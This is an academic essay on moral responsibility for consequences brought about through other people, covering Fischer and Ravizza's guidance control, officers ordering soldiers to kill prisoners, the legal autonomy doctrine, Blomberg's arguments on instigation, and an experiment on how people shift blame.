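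*Joint Assassins* needs an additional rule. Charlie and Betty, each unaware of the other, fire at the president at the same moment. Both bullets hit at once, and either would have killed her. If we test Charlie as we tested Joan, we keep Betty's shot in place because it really happened, and the president dies whatever he does. The same would be true of Betty, so nobody would be even partly responsible for the death. Fischer and Ravizza find that plainly unacceptable. They suggest that when two sequences actually operate and produce the same event, we should "bracket" one of them while testing the other. If we bracket Betty's shot, the president would have survived had Charlie not fired, and the same holds for Betty if we bracket Charlie's. They say bracketing is inappropriate where there is no such overdetermination.

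They did not work this rule out in detail, and Brown, in *Moral Responsibility and Jointly Determined Consequences*, argues that their account cannot handle ordinary cases in which several people determine an outcome together. For example, five officers on a military tribunal might vote unanimously to execute a prisoner when three votes would have been enough. If we bracket nothing, no officer's vote affects the outcome. If we bracket all four of an officer's colleagues, her vote alone is not enough to have the prisoner executed. Bracketing two colleagues gives the sensible result, but nothing in the case tells us which two. That may not matter much, since any two will do, but the rule needs to be more complicated than the one for Charlie and Betty.

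### "It would have happened anyway"

The excuse that a death was going to happen anyway rests on a principle that Fischer and Ravizza state and reject. The principle is that if people are not responsible for one state of affairs, and it guarantees another, they are not responsible for the other either. Under this principle, Sam would not be responsible for the fact that the mayor was shot, because he is not responsible for the device in his brain, and the device guaranteed that the mayor would be shot.

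When one state of affairs is enough to make another true, Fischer and Ravizza let responsibility carry over from the first to the second only if the second is also responsive relative to the sequence that produced the first. Sam's responsibility for shooting the mayor therefore carries over to the fact that the mayor was shot. Joan is responsible for the missile's hitting a particular district, but the condition keeps that from making her responsible for the bombing of Washington.

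Carl Ginet, who thinks people are responsible only for what they could have avoided, is not persuaded. Fischer quotes him as holding that an assassin with a backup is not responsible for the mayor's dying when he did, because the assassin could not have avoided it. The assassin could have avoided hitting the mayor with his own bullet, which he intended to be enough to kill him. Ginet thinks responsibility for that makes the assassin just as reprehensible as he would have been without a backup. Fischer finds it odd that someone could be responsible for a death's happening as a result of his action but not for its happening, though he acknowledges that the dispute may make no difference in practice.

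Someone who follows Ginet can therefore still blame an officer as severely as anyone else does, just as Zimmerman can when a bullet misses. The dispute is about what the officer is to blame for, which still matters to the theory of responsibility. Michon (2018), in *La responsabilité pour ce qui est inévitable*, defends the view that people can be responsible for unavoidable consequences of both actions and omissions. Michon thinks that the failure of this defence would weaken Frankfurt's argument about actions themselves, but not destroy it.

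### The officer's order, step by step

Fischer and Ravizza's 1992 paper contains no case of one person ordering another to do something. While discussing complex states of affairs, they mention that several people's agency can contribute to an outcome and that in some such cases one agent controls another, but they expressly leave "the full range of relevant possibilities" aside. The results below therefore extend their definition to officers and are not their own claims.

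In the original case, an officer orders a patrol to shoot a prisoner who has surrendered, and a soldier who could have refused kills him. The first stage raises few problems. The officer gave the order after thinking about it in the ordinary way. If the prisoner had been a colonel with useful information, or a journalist had been watching, the officer would presumably have seen a reason to keep him alive. In at least one such scenario, the officer would have acted on that reason and said, "Hold him until morning." We can treat saying this as the alternative action.

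Whether the second condition holds depends on how we classify the soldier's shot. If we treat it, like the bullet's flight, as part of the process that leads from the order to the death, then when we imagine a different order, we can also imagine the soldier acting differently. The officer says "Hold him", the patrol obeys, and the prisoner lives. The process is of the same type, since the soldiers are still doing what their officer tells them. The sequence is then responsive, and the officer has guidance control of the fact that the prisoner dies.

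But we might also treat the shot as a triggering event, since the soldier made up his own mind and his shot started the bullet on its way. The rule that removes triggering events which did not occur would not remove the shot, because it did occur. Fischer and Ravizza also tell us to "hold fixed" the actions of other agents in the actual sequence. Read literally, this means imagining that the soldier still shoots after the officer has told him not to. The prisoner would die either way, so the officer would be no more responsible for his death than Joan is for the bombing. The same would be true of any general who has never fired a shot himself, which Fischer and Ravizza can hardly have intended.

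Fischer and Ravizza's remarks about triggering events conflict on whether a soldier's free decision to shoot counts as one. In a passage that Clarke quotes from their 1998 book, they insist that lightning initiates a house fire even if earlier atmospheric events led inevitably to the lightning. So a triggering event can itself have a cause, and a soldier's free decision seems to qualify at least as well as lightning does. But the book also discusses a man who fails to rescue a drowning child, and whom sharks would have eaten if he had swum out. Fischer and Ravizza deny that the sharks' sensing him would be a triggering event, because his own jump into the water would have triggered it. By that reasoning, the order triggers the soldier's shot, and the shot is part of the process.

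The most natural solution is to hold fixed only those actions of other people that don't depend on what the agent does. We then hold Elizabeth's launch fixed, because it doesn't depend on what Joan does, but let the soldier's shot change with the officer's order. This gives the right answer in the simple case without changing the answers in the original examples.

Soldiers who need no encouragement pose a difficulty for this account. Suppose a soldier has already decided to kill a prisoner at midnight. At eleven the officer gives the order, and the soldier, pleased to have official approval, shoots at once because of it. If the officer had said "Hold him", the soldier would have waited and shot the prisoner at midnight. If the midnight shot counts as a separate triggering event that never occurred, we assume it would not happen, and the officer has guidance control of the death. If it is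 just a later version of the same shot, the prisoner dies whatever the officer says, and the officer lacks guidance control. I think we should treat the two shots as separate, because Fischer and Ravizza distinguish particular outcomes by their causal histories, and only the shot at eleven had the officer's order in its history.

Even in the simple case, the test shows only that the officer had the right kind of control over the fact that the prisoner died and the fact that the soldier killed him. It does not show that the officer is still responsible if the soldier chose freely. People who think that someone else's later free choice removes a person's responsibility could accept every step above and say that guidance control is not enough for responsibility.

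### A major on the radio

Now suppose Major Lund is listening on the radio. If the officer says anything other than "Shoot him", Lund will overrule him and give the order himself. The officer doesn't know this. He gives the order for his own reasons, the soldier shoots, and Lund never speaks.

Lund resembles Jack but would intervene at a different point. Jack's device would have prevented Sam from backing out, whereas Lund leaves the officer able to say "Hold him" but would make those words ineffective. The verdict on the officer therefore depends on the second stage, specifically on whether the order Lund would have given is a triggering event.

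If Lund's order is a triggering event, we imagine the officer saying "Hold him" and Lund remaining silent, because Lund did not actually give the order. The prisoner then lives, so the officer has guidance control of the prisoner's death. But Lund would have spoken only because the officer refused, just as the sharks would have attacked only because the man jumped in. If that prevents Lund's order from being a triggering event, we have to imagine him giving it when the officer refuses. The prisoner then dies whatever the officer says, so the officer lacks guidance control of the death.

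The 1998 book suggests that the order is a triggering event. In a variation on the shark case, the sharks are penned, and a man who wants the child to drown will release them if anyone attempts a rescue. Fischer and Ravizza keep the gate shut in their test, apparently because they consider its opening a triggering event, although the rescuer's jump would have prompted that too. Lund, who would also have had to decide to intervene, seems more like the man at the gate than like the sharks.

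Clarke objects that this puts too much weight on whether a person makes the change. If an excited shark would have rammed the gate open, he thinks we should judge the man on the beach as we would if somebody had opened it. He makes a similar point by adapting John Locke's example of a man who stays in a room to talk to a friend. In one version, the door is unlocked but would quickly be locked if the man tried to leave. Clarke thinks it should not matter whether a person or a machine would lock it.

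These cases are about people who fail to act. Clarke thinks that the man on the beach is not responsible for failing to save the child even if the sharks are in a pen, but he accepts that people can be responsible for actions they could not have avoided. His view of these cases therefore doesn't excuse an officer who has given a murderous order. His point about machines still applies, though. Suppose Lund is replaced by an automatic transmitter that sends an order to shoot whenever the officer sends any other order. It would be strange if the officer were responsible for the death when the backup was a major but not when it was a transmitter.

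Fischer postpones the question of triggering events to later work, but gives another reason for his verdict about the penned sharks. He says we should keep the actual conditions and subtract those that would have arisen only if the agent had acted differently. He and Ravizza treat irresistible urges that a person would have felt but didn't in this way, and he thinks we should treat obstacles in the outside world the same way. On this principle, we subtract Lund's order.

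I would want that answer, but the principle doesn't clearly imply it. The sharks in the original case count because they are already in the water with nothing to hold them back. Lund is already on the radio and has made up his mind, and nothing is holding him back either. If what matters is that a threat is present and ready to act, he is more like the free sharks than the penned ones.

Whether we can exclude Lund depends on how we describe the process. If it is the patrol's obedience to this officer, Lund's overruling him would be a process of another type, and we can ignore it. If it is the patrol's obedience to whoever is most senior, Lund's intervention would be a process of the same type, and the prisoner dies. Both descriptions are true of what happened when the soldier shot the prisoner.

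Fischer admits that he has no theory of how to tell one type of process from another. He replies that this does little harm if we are unsure about processes in exactly the cases where we are unsure about responsibility. That may be true of some cases, but in Lund's case our judgement about responsibility is fairly clear even though the definition is not. If we had concluded that the officer was to blame for the death, because he wanted the prisoner shot, gave the order and was obeyed, we would not usually reconsider on learning that a major had been listening.

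Clarke has another objection to "types of process" that is less serious for commanders. He imagines a man who strolls along the beach while a child drowns. If the man had swum out and saved the child, his movements would have affected the child through a process very different from the actual one, so the definition gives us nothing suitable to compare. But an officer's "Hold him" reaches the soldier in the same way as "Shoot him". Silence would be harder to compare, but the definition needs only one suitable alternative action, and the contrary order is one.

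A better rule for orders might be to ignore any cause of death that had not started to operate when the officer gave the order. We would then ignore Lund, who was ready to act but had not yet done anything to the prisoner, and the transmitter. We would still take account of Elizabeth's missile, which was already in the air. But we would also have to ignore the free sharks, which had not done anything yet either, and so hold the man responsible for failing to save a child he could never have reached. The rule would therefore have to apply to actions but not omissions. Fischer considers it a virtue of his account that it treats the two alike, so he would have to give that up to adopt the rule. Accounts based on difference-making do not refer to triggering events and handle cases like Lund's in another way.

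Timing matters under any of these rules. If Lund and the officer both give the order at the same moment, and the soldier acts on both, they are like Charlie and Betty. Each order was enough on its own, so we bracket one while testing the other, and both men are responsible for the death. Now suppose Lund has already ordered the patrol to shoot one of its three prisoners. The patrol will certainly do so, and the officer can only choose which one. If he names the oldest, he may be responsible for the fact that this man died rather than one of the others. But if he had no part in Lund's order, he is in Joan's position and is not responsible for the fact that a prisoner died.

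### Officers who cannot see the reason

The first stage of the account also faces objections, which affect what an officer's state of mind must have been. Todd and Tognazzini describe Tony, who slaps someone in the face to amuse a friend. Tony can see that other people's pain is a reason not to slap them, but he would not see this person's pain as such a reason in any possible scenario where the same kind of mechanism operates. It seems unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason he could not recognise. Yet he may still pass the test for moderate responsiveness, because he recognises many other reasons and can act on them.

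Calling Tony's pattern of recognition too strange to count as understandable does not help, because he would then fail the test whenever he used the same mechanism. We would have to excuse him for slapping Jessica, even though he knows very well that her pain is a reason not to.

Todd and Tognazzini consider three repairs. The first assumes that anyone who can recognise one reason can recognise them all, but people do seem to have blind spots. The second assumes this only for reasons of the same type, so that anyone who can see that one person's pain matters can see that another's does. They find this attractive but point out that someone could be blind to a whole type of reason and still pass the test by recognising reasons of other types. They prefer to add a requirement that there be a possible scenario in which the same mechanism operates, the sufficient reason that was actually present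 still exists, and the agent recognises it.

Armies sometimes contain people who resemble Tony. An officer might treat most prisoners decently but be unable to see that the life of a prisoner from one militia matters at all. If he has such a prisoner shot because guarding him is a nuisance, he may well have guidance control of the order under the original test, but he does not under the repaired one. This will make some people uncomfortable, because it appears to excuse officers for having learned to despise their enemies.

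The repair excuses fewer officers than one might fear. It excuses an officer only if he is unable to recognise the reason, not if he is merely unaccustomed to thinking about it. If he would have hesitated on learning that the prisoner had gone to his old school, he can recognise through the same mechanism that the prisoner's life matters, and so he passes the repaired test. An officer who cannot recognise this may still be derivatively responsible for that inability, for example if he chose for years to spend his time with people who encouraged it. There may be a few officers whom nothing could have brought to recognise it. I think the repair is right to exempt them from blame, but they can still be removed from command.

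The requirement that the mechanism be the agent's own raises a different problem, because whether people meet it depends on how they see themselves. A warlord's family might have taught him since infancy that nobody may judge him. He might reason well, understand what his prisoners suffer and occasionally spare one out of pity. But if he has never believed he is a fair target for blame, then on Fischer's account he has not made his reasoning his own and lacks guidance control of the murders he orders. This seems wrong, since his belief that he is above criticism looks like one of his faults.

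A defender could reply that the relevant beliefs are about a type of mechanism, and that people usually acquire them in childhood. If the warlord's brothers got angry when he hit them, and he came to accept that they had a point, he took responsibility for his ordinary reasoning then. He uses the same kind of reasoning when he gives orders, so he cannot disown it because he now has an army. This reply covers most commanders, but not a warlord who has never accepted anyone's anger as fair, and Fischer describes his account as "subjective" in this respect. We would do better to give up that part of the account than to let people avoid blame by never having believed that they deserve any. We would then need another way to explain why decisions that a device produces are not the agent's own, perhaps by looking only at how the mechanism came about.

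### When the officer knows about the major

Sam did not know about the device in his brain, and the officer did not know about Lund. Real officers often know who would give the order if they refused, because that person is their deputy or has just threatened to replace them. Levy (2002), in *Excusing responsibility for the inevitable*, accepts that inevitability does not normally excuse people if the backup never intervenes. But he argues that people who know about the backup and what it would do might be excused, even though they act, as we say, of their own free will.

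Knowledge might matter here. Sam thought that the mayor's life depended on his decision. An officer who knows about Lund still has to decide whether to give the order himself, but as far as he can tell, the prisoner's life does not depend on that decision.

Fischer and Ravizza's account already partly allows for such an officer, because it excludes people who bring something about solely because they believe they cannot prevent it. Suppose two officers both know that Lund will have a prisoner killed whatever they do. The first has wanted the man dead for a week and gives the order with pleasure. The second would have spared him, but gives the order because the man will be killed anyway and he can at least make it quick. The second officer may fall under the exclusion, since he resembles Joan, who could only choose where the missile would land. The first officer does not fall under it, because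 his knowledge of Lund played no part in his decision.

If awareness alone were enough for Levy's exception, it might excuse the first officer too, which seems too generous. He could have obtained his excuse by telephoning Lund beforehand to make sure somebody would give the order if he didn't. If Lund knew that his deputy would act if he refused, and the deputy knew the same about another officer, each of them could claim the exception. We would then be close to concluding that nobody is responsible, which Fischer and Ravizza thought plainly wrong in *Joint Assassins*. The exception is more plausible if the officer's knowledge must actually have influenced what he did.

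Even then, it excuses less than officers may hope. The second officer may not be to blame for the fact that the prisoner died, but he still chose to give the order, and he has to explain why he did not refuse and leave Lund to do it. His explanation also depends on whether he had good grounds for his belief about Lund. A major who says on the radio that he will have a prisoner shot may change his mind once a junior officer has refused in front of the whole patrol.

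## Whether a subordinate's free choice ends the superior's responsibility

The soldier who shoots the prisoner could have refused. Many lawyers and some philosophers think this is enough to end the officer's responsibility for the killing, even if the officer had guidance control of the death. Anglo-American criminal lawyers call the principle behind this view the *autonomy doctrine*. In a statement of it that Blomberg quotes, the jurist Glanville Williams says that someone who starts a dangerous or criminal plan will often be responsible for what happens if nobody else intervenes. But a second person who acts later becomes the responsible actor instead if they are old enough and of sound mind, know exactly what they are doing, and are not under intimidation or other pressure that the first person caused.

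H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the doctrine its best-known defence in *Causation in the Law* (1959). In one of their examples, a man throws a lit cigarette into some bracken. Just as the flames are dying, a second man, acting on his own, deliberately pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré hold that the second man, not the first, caused the forest fire, although the first would have caused it if an ordinary breeze had revived the flames. They also distinguish persuading a person from causing a physical event, because the person being persuaded still has to understand the reason given and decide to act on it.

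Hart and Honoré still held instigators responsible, because they treated inducing someone to do wrong as a separate ground of responsibility. The legal scholar Sanford Kadish explained the law of complicity in a similar way. If the killer's free choice means that the instigator did not cause the death, courts need another basis for convicting the instigator, so they make the instigator's liability depend on the killer's crime. An officer who has ordered a murder therefore gains little in court by arguing that the killer chose freely.

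A moral version of the doctrine would help the officer more. It implies that he is to blame for giving a wicked order, but that only the soldier is to blame for the killing. Part of its appeal is that it acknowledges the soldier's decision to kill. If we describe the soldier as a link in a chain between the officer's words and the prisoner's death, we seem to forget that decision, and we offer him an excuse he doesn't deserve. But we can hold the soldier fully responsible without releasing the officer, unless something about the soldier's decision removes the officer's responsibility, and Blomberg argues that nothing about it does.

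### A gun and a secret

Blomberg compares two ways Stringer might get Mouzone killed. In *Testimony*, the case described earlier, he tells Omar who murdered the person Omar loved. He knows Omar well enough to estimate a 0.8 probability that Mouzone will die as a result, though Omar could resist his desire for revenge. In *Lone Killer*, Stringer shoots at Mouzone himself with a handgun, knowing that the probability of killing him is again 0.8. Mouzone dies in both cases. Because the probabilities are equal, any difference in blame can't be due to the gun being more reliable than Omar.

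The argument that Stringer is equally to blame for both killings runs as follows:

1. In each case Stringer directly controls a bodily act. He moves his finger in *Lone Killer*, and his lips, tongue and vocal cords in *Testimony*. He knows what he is doing and what it means morally, he is capable of moral feeling, and his motives are his own. He is therefore responsible for the act.
2. The act is wrong and expresses ill will, because he does it in order to have Mouzone killed. He is therefore blameworthy for it.
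3. Suppose someone is blameworthy for an act at least partly because they intended and foresaw that it would probably cause a certain result. If it does cause that result, in roughly the way they intended and foresaw, they are also blameworthy for the result and for bringing it about.
4. Stringer's finger movement causes Mouzone's death in roughly the way he intended. His words cause Omar to kill Mouzone, also in roughly the way he intended.
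5. Stringer is therefore blameworthy for the killing in both cases.

The phrase "roughly the way" excludes flukes. If an officer ordered a prisoner shot, and the order upset a truck driver so much that he crashed and killed the prisoner, the officer would have got the death he wanted, but not in the way he intended.

Most people accept the third step for guns. Once Stringer pulls the trigger, he no longer controls the bullet, and a bird could fly into its path. We still hold him responsible for the death, not just for moving his finger.

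The second step is more doubtful, at least in *Testimony*. Omar arguably has a right to know who murdered the person he loved, and a friend who told him for Omar's sake might have done nothing wrong. Blomberg answers that Stringer is blameworthy for speaking partly because of what he meant his words to bring about. This won't satisfy someone who thinks a bad motive cannot make it wrong to tell the truth. But the doubt doesn't apply to the officer, since no soldier has a right to be told to shoot a prisoner.

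Blomberg concludes that Stringer is fully, but not solely, blameworthy for what Omar does. "Fully" means that Stringer has no excuse and is blameworthy in proportion to the badness he intended and foresaw. Omar is fully blameworthy too. Blomberg rejects what critics call the "pie model", on which there is a fixed amount of blame to divide, so a larger share for one person leaves less for the other.

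The two may still be blameworthy to different degrees, because each is judged by his own attitudes. If Omar kills Mouzone with a brutality that Stringer had no reason to expect, the brutality counts only against Omar. Similarly, an officer who orders a shooting is not to blame for torture that the soldier adds on his own initiative, unless the officer had reason to expect it.

### Causing a free choice

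Some philosophers, including Carl Ginet, hold that free actions have no causes. If so, Stringer's words did not cause Omar to kill Mouzone, and the fourth step fails. Blomberg finds this hard to reconcile with ordinary life, in which we ask people for directions and they freely answer because we asked. He also thinks people who believe free choices are undetermined can accept his argument. Suppose Stringer poisons Mouzone's food and Omar has the antidote. It is up to Omar whether the poisoning causes Mouzone's death, but if he withholds the antidote, it does. In the same way, it can be up to Omar whether Stringer's words cause a death. Omar can also be both free and predictable. He may have become vengeful through difficult choices that nobody could have foreseen, and now act as people who know him would expect.

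Hart and Honoré could reply that a reason still doesn't work the way poison does. That may be true, but it is hard to see why it would lessen Stringer's responsibility, since he gave Omar this reason because he knew Omar would act on it. If "cause" is the wrong word for that relation, we can replace it with "lead to" in the third and fourth steps without making the argument less plausible.

A different objection accepts that Stringer has some responsibility for Omar's act but says it is of a lesser kind. The philosopher Alfred Mele distinguishes "first-class" responsibility from the "second-class" responsibility of a drunk driver, who could not avoid the crash when it happened but is responsible because he chose to drink. Stringer's responsibility for the killing also comes from something he did earlier. Blomberg accepts this, but denies that it makes Stringer less blameworthy. We usually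 think less badly of the drunk driver than of a murderer because he was reckless and had no wish to kill anyone. If he had got drunk in order to lose control of the car and kill pedestrians, we would not make that allowance. (Mele has told Blomberg that he did not mean "second-class" to imply less blame.)

Blomberg gives a similar explanation of why it sounds milder to hold people responsible for outcomes than for actions. Suppose Mouzone's bodyguard, Lamar, fell asleep at his post. Somebody might tell him, "Mouzone is dead, and it's your fault!" We tend to speak this way about people who have been careless. An officer who says he is responsible only for the outcome of his order makes himself sound careless, though he meant the prisoner to die.

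The most interesting objection is that Stringer has less control over Omar's decision than over a bullet he fires himself. Once Stringer has fired, whether the bullet kills Mouzone depends on relatively few things. Omar's decision depends on everything else he wants and believes, and he might abandon his plan if he saw a police car outside Mouzone's house. Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias hold that an agent is responsible for a result only if the agent's behaviour is the most robust cause of it among all earlier events. Roughly, a cause is robust if it would still have produced the result in various other circumstances. On this view, the most robust cause of Mouzone's death would normally be Omar's own intention, in which case Stringer would not be responsible for the death.

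Blomberg replies that people can be fully to blame for deaths they bring about through very fragile causal chains. A murderer might use an elaborate Rube Goldberg machine that would fail if a single marble rolled the wrong way. He also uses Mele's case of Diana, a supremely intelligent being in a deterministic universe. She creates a zygote because she has worked out that it will grow into a man who, thirty years later, will do exactly what she wants. If she wants him to kill Mouzone, Blomberg thinks she is responsible for the killing. Almost any change in circumstances would have spoiled her plan, but she knew that no such change would occur. He thinks robustness matters because it usually makes results easier to foresee.

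Commanders don't have Diana's knowledge, so they have to rely on robustness. The members of a patrol obey their officer whether they are tired or rested, and whether or not they like the prisoner, so he can foresee that they will shoot. Blomberg points out that authority normally makes causation through other people more robust and easier to foresee. The objection is therefore weakest where soldiers are disciplined and stronger where they are unruly, though Johannes Himmelreich thinks that a commander in any case controls a risk and not the particular killing.

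### Legal policy and complicity

Even if the moral version of the autonomy doctrine is false, the legal version may be a good rule for courts. Blomberg partly agrees. Judges and juries consider a case from the outside, after the event, and seldom know how well someone like Stringer could predict what someone like Omar would do. They have good reason to treat telling the truth differently from firing a gun. Threats, lies and orders are better evidence than true statements that a person meant harm and could foresee it. But whether Stringer is morally to blame doesn't depend on what anyone could prove.

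To support this, Blomberg describes a third case, *Deception*, in which the person Omar loved died in an accidental fall. Stringer fabricates evidence that Mouzone was the murderer, and Omar kills Mouzone. The probability that Omar would do so was again 0.8. Many people would blame Stringer for this killing, or at least for the outcome that Omar killed. Yet Stringer could foresee what Omar would do just as well in *Testimony*. An American court could convict Stringer of instigating murder in *Deception*. A German court could convict him and Omar each as a perpetrator, under a doctrine called "the perpetrator behind the perpetrator". According to Blomberg, neither court could convict Stringer of anything in *Testimony*.

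If getting someone to kill can make a person responsible in the same way as killing, the law may not need a separate category of complicity. Michael Moore and Saba Bazargan-Forward have argued that separate liability for accomplices is unnecessary. John Gardner, by contrast, thinks that each of us has to justify only our own actions, but adds that "my actions include my actions of contributing to your actions". On this view, the soldier has to justify the shooting, and the officer has to justify contributing to it by giving the order. Blomberg thinks the officer may have to justify the shooting as well.

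In the officer's case the difference is small, because he can hardly justify his contribution without justifying the shooting. It is larger for people who play minor parts. A clerk who types the order, understands it and doesn't care what happens to the prisoner seems complicit, but it seems excessive to call him a murderer. Blomberg's argument doesn't imply that he is one, because he didn't type the order with the aim of getting anybody killed.

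### Luck and careless orders

Blomberg assumes that outcome luck is real, so his argument will not persuade people who think responsibility depends only on what a person wills. But their view doesn't support the autonomy doctrine either. Stringer wills the same thing in *Testimony* as in *Lone Killer*, so on their view Omar's free choice would make no more difference to Stringer's responsibility than the bird does.

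The restriction to intended harm matters more for commanders. Suppose an officer knows that a patrol has beaten prisoners before, and tells it to make a new prisoner talk by morning. The men beat the prisoner to death. The officer wanted information and would have preferred the prisoner to live, so the third step doesn't apply to him as it stands. Blomberg finds it plausible that someone who recklessly or negligently leads another person to do wrong is responsible for that wrong, though less than fully blameworthy, but his main argument doesn't establish this.

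Blomberg does mention an example from Holly Smith in which a doctor negligently fails to tell a colleague that the traditional treatment for premature babies has a harmful side effect. The colleague uses the treatment, and it harms a baby. Smith holds the doctor blameworthy for the harm, and Blomberg adds that the doctor is equally blameworthy for the colleague's use of the treatment. This is an easier case than the patrol, because the colleague did not know the treatment was dangerous, while the men knew what they were doing.

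The autonomy doctrine is more attractive when the first person meant no harm. It would be intolerable if we all had to plan around every crime that others might freely commit. A shopkeeper who sells a kitchen knife may therefore assume that the customer will not stab anyone, unless he has a particular reason to doubt it. The officer had a particular reason to doubt his men, and he gave them a task that invited them to repeat what they had done.

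### What an order adds

Some philosophers agree that an officer can be to blame for a soldier's free act but deny that intentionally causing it is enough. They think the two people must also have some special tie, which Stringer and Omar lack. Blomberg considers the case *Authority*, in which Stringer, the acting leader of a criminal organisation, orders a lower-ranking man, Roland, to kill Mouzone, and Roland does. Blomberg finds it relatively unproblematic that Stringer is responsible for this killing, but there are several explanations of why he is.

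Atenasio and Bazargan-Forward explain Stringer's responsibility by authorisation. When Stringer gives the order and Roland accepts it, they implicitly agree that Roland will act on Stringer's behalf. Blomberg thinks Stringer's authority matters only because it lets him foresee that Roland will obey.

Garcia-Godinez argues that a principal, meaning someone for whom a proxy acts, is not automatically responsible for everything the proxy intends to do on their behalf. It depends on what power the principal gave the proxy. This fits orders well. An officer who sends a soldier to guard a prisoner has not authorised him to shoot the prisoner, even if the soldier believes he is doing the officer a favour.

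But authorisation doesn't seem necessary for blame. Suppose a conscript obeys an order to shoot because he is afraid of prison. He and the officer have hardly agreed on anything, yet this hardly makes the officer less to blame. Or suppose an officer truthfully tells a soldier that a prisoner killed the soldier's brother, then gives him a loaded rifle and an hour alone with the prisoner. The officer adds, "I am not authorising you to do anything," and the soldier shoots the prisoner. If the officer said this only to protect himself, it would be absurd to excuse him because of it. A defender of the authorisation view could reply that he tacitly authorised the shooting. But we would then be inferring the authorisation from what he intended and expected, which is what Blomberg thinks makes him to blame.

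A second explanation is that an order can make two people act together. Wiland, in *Moral advice and joint agency*, points out that people who belong to a group agent can do very different things. The conductor of an orchestra makes no sound, and a basketball coach doesn't play, but each takes part in what the orchestra or team does. Wiland uses this to argue that an adviser who understands why an act is right, and an advisee who does it on trust, can together do the right thing for the right reason. If that is correct, an officer who orders a shooting out of malice and the soldier who carries it out should also be able to do the wrong thing together.

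This view has difficulty with cases in which advice is followed long after it is given. In one of Wiland's examples, your grandfather advises you when you are young not to retire at 65, and you decide to take his advice decades later, after he has died. It is hard to believe that the two of you are doing anything together. Wiland therefore limits his conclusions to cases in which the advisee acts fairly soon and the adviser stays nearby, ready to help. In *Joint Guidance*, Mattei (2025) requires more of any joint action. Each participant must keep the shared task in mind, including the others' parts in it, and have a sense of being jointly committed. An officer who directs a patrol by radio could meet these conditions. A general who signed a standing order to shoot prisoners and then died probably could not, but he may still be to blame for shootings that the order brought about.

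Story (2020), in *Essays Concerning the Social Dimensions of Human Agency*, offers a way to explain the dead general's responsibility. He builds on an idea from Roth (2004), in *Shared Agency and Contralateral Commitments*, that one person can act directly on another's intention, much as people act on their own. On Story's account, someone who gives an order normally communicates an intention about what another person will do, and that person normally takes up the intention and carries it out without deciding afresh whether to do so. Suppose a chief executive tells a company spokesman to announce that profits are rising when they are falling, and she dies days before he makes the announcement. Story thinks it would be odd to say that they made the announcement together, but he thinks she is still responsible for it because the spokesman was carrying out her intention.

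This also explains how advice differs from orders. An adviser tells people about their reasons and leaves the decision to them, whereas someone giving an order has already made the decision. Story thinks that people who advise or persuade others are not normally responsible for what the others do, except in cases such as deception or coercion. That would excuse Stringer in *Testimony*, but he may not be a normal case because, unlike most advisers, he gives his advice in order to get somebody killed.

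Story's tie also seems too easily broken to be necessary for blame. Suppose the soldier spends ten minutes considering the prisoner's rank, the likelihood of a court martial and his own dislike of the prisoner before he decides to shoot. He has treated the order as one reason among several and reached his own decision, so he has not simply carried out the officer's intention. Yet it would be strange if his deliberation made the officer less to blame for the killing.

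Although none of these ties is necessary, an order adds more than a reliable way of causing a death. Story observes that people who give orders can usually tell the other person to stop if they come to think the action is going badly. An officer who has second thoughts while the soldier is walking the prisoner to a ditch can shout to him, and the soldier will probably obey. Stringer can't call Omar off, because Omar is not acting on his instructions. So an officer who gives the order and then watches in silence does wrong both by giving it and by failing to withdraw it.

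The officer also wrongs the soldier. Blomberg suggests that Stringer may be to blame for corrupting Omar as well as for the killing, since he made Omar blameworthy for it. This complaint is stronger against an officer, who is supposed to look after his soldiers and has used their training in obedience to turn one of them into a murderer.

### Soldiers as tools

Williams's statement of the autonomy doctrine doesn't cover people who are ignorant of what they are doing or under pressure from the first person. Suppose an officer tells a soldier that a harmless prisoner is about to set off a bomb, or threatens to have the soldier's family killed unless he shoots. If the soldier then kills the prisoner, the officer remains responsible even under the doctrine. The soldier's excuse doesn't make the officer more to blame for the death than an officer with a willing soldier. Thinking that it does,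 because nobody else shares the blame, relies on the pie model again. The officer who lies or makes threats may still be worse overall, because he has also deceived or terrorised a soldier.

A person can also be used by someone else and still be guilty. In a German example that Blomberg quotes, a man wants to kill a particular enemy. Someone else falsely tells him that a passer-by is that enemy, and he shoots the passer-by dead. He is guilty of murder, because he meant to kill the person in front of him and mistaking who it was is no defence. German lawyers regard the deceiver as a perpetrator too, who killed the passer-by through a "blind" gunman.

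Story compares people who obey orders with a telemanipulator, a mechanical arm for handling hazardous objects at a distance. A skilled operator thinks about what to pick up, not how to make the arm pick it up. Officers often think about soldiers in much the same way, deciding which bridge a patrol will take without considering how to persuade it to go there. But soldiers have their own beliefs and aims, and they normally stay alert for reasons to abandon an order. Story's example is an employee delivering a package who stops to help someone in urgent need. This readiness to reconsider is part of what makes an obedient act the subordinate's own, even if he did not think about whether to obey.

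Not everyone who obeys without thinking has lost this readiness. Story contrasts a soldier who is disposed to obey because he believes in the cause with one who obeys every order because he was brainwashed. He suggests, as a first attempt, that obedience is autonomous if the person freely chose a course that would foreseeably involve such orders and can still withdraw from it. The brainwashed soldier fails this test even if he volunteered for the brainwashing, because he can no longer withdraw. He may be to blame for volunteering, but he is closer to a tool when he shoots. A young man raised by a militia since childhood to despise its prisoners is somewhere in between. He can disobey, but he may find it very hard to see why he should. That may reduce his blame for a killing, but it doesn't reduce the blame of the commander who ordered it and who may have arranged his upbringing.

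### Whom people punish

The autonomy doctrine may owe some of its appeal to a habit of blaming whoever made the last decision. *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher 2012) tested this with students in Zurich. Each group of four had one player A, one player B and two players C, and divided 20 points worth real money. The fair division gave everyone 5 points, while the unfair one gave A and B 9 each and the two Cs 1 each. Player A could choose a division or leave the choice to B, who then had to make it. Afterwards, one randomly selected C could spend a point to take up to seven points in total away from the other players.

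Hardly anyone punished a fair division. After an unfair one, the average punishments depended heavily on who had chosen it:

| What happened | Points taken from A | Points taken from B |
|---|---|---|
| A chose the unfair division | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| A left the choice to B, who was unfair | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A left the choice to a computerised die, which came up unfair | 2.98 | 0.68 |
| A could only be fair or leave the choice to B, who was unfair | 1.53 | 2.85 |

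By leaving the choice to B, A avoided more than two thirds of the punishment for an unfair division. Many players seem to have expected this. When nobody could punish them, 17% of the As delegated, compared with 56% when a C could. In another version, where players repeated the game for ten rounds with changing partners, the Cs did not learn to punish delegators more, and the As delegated more often over time.

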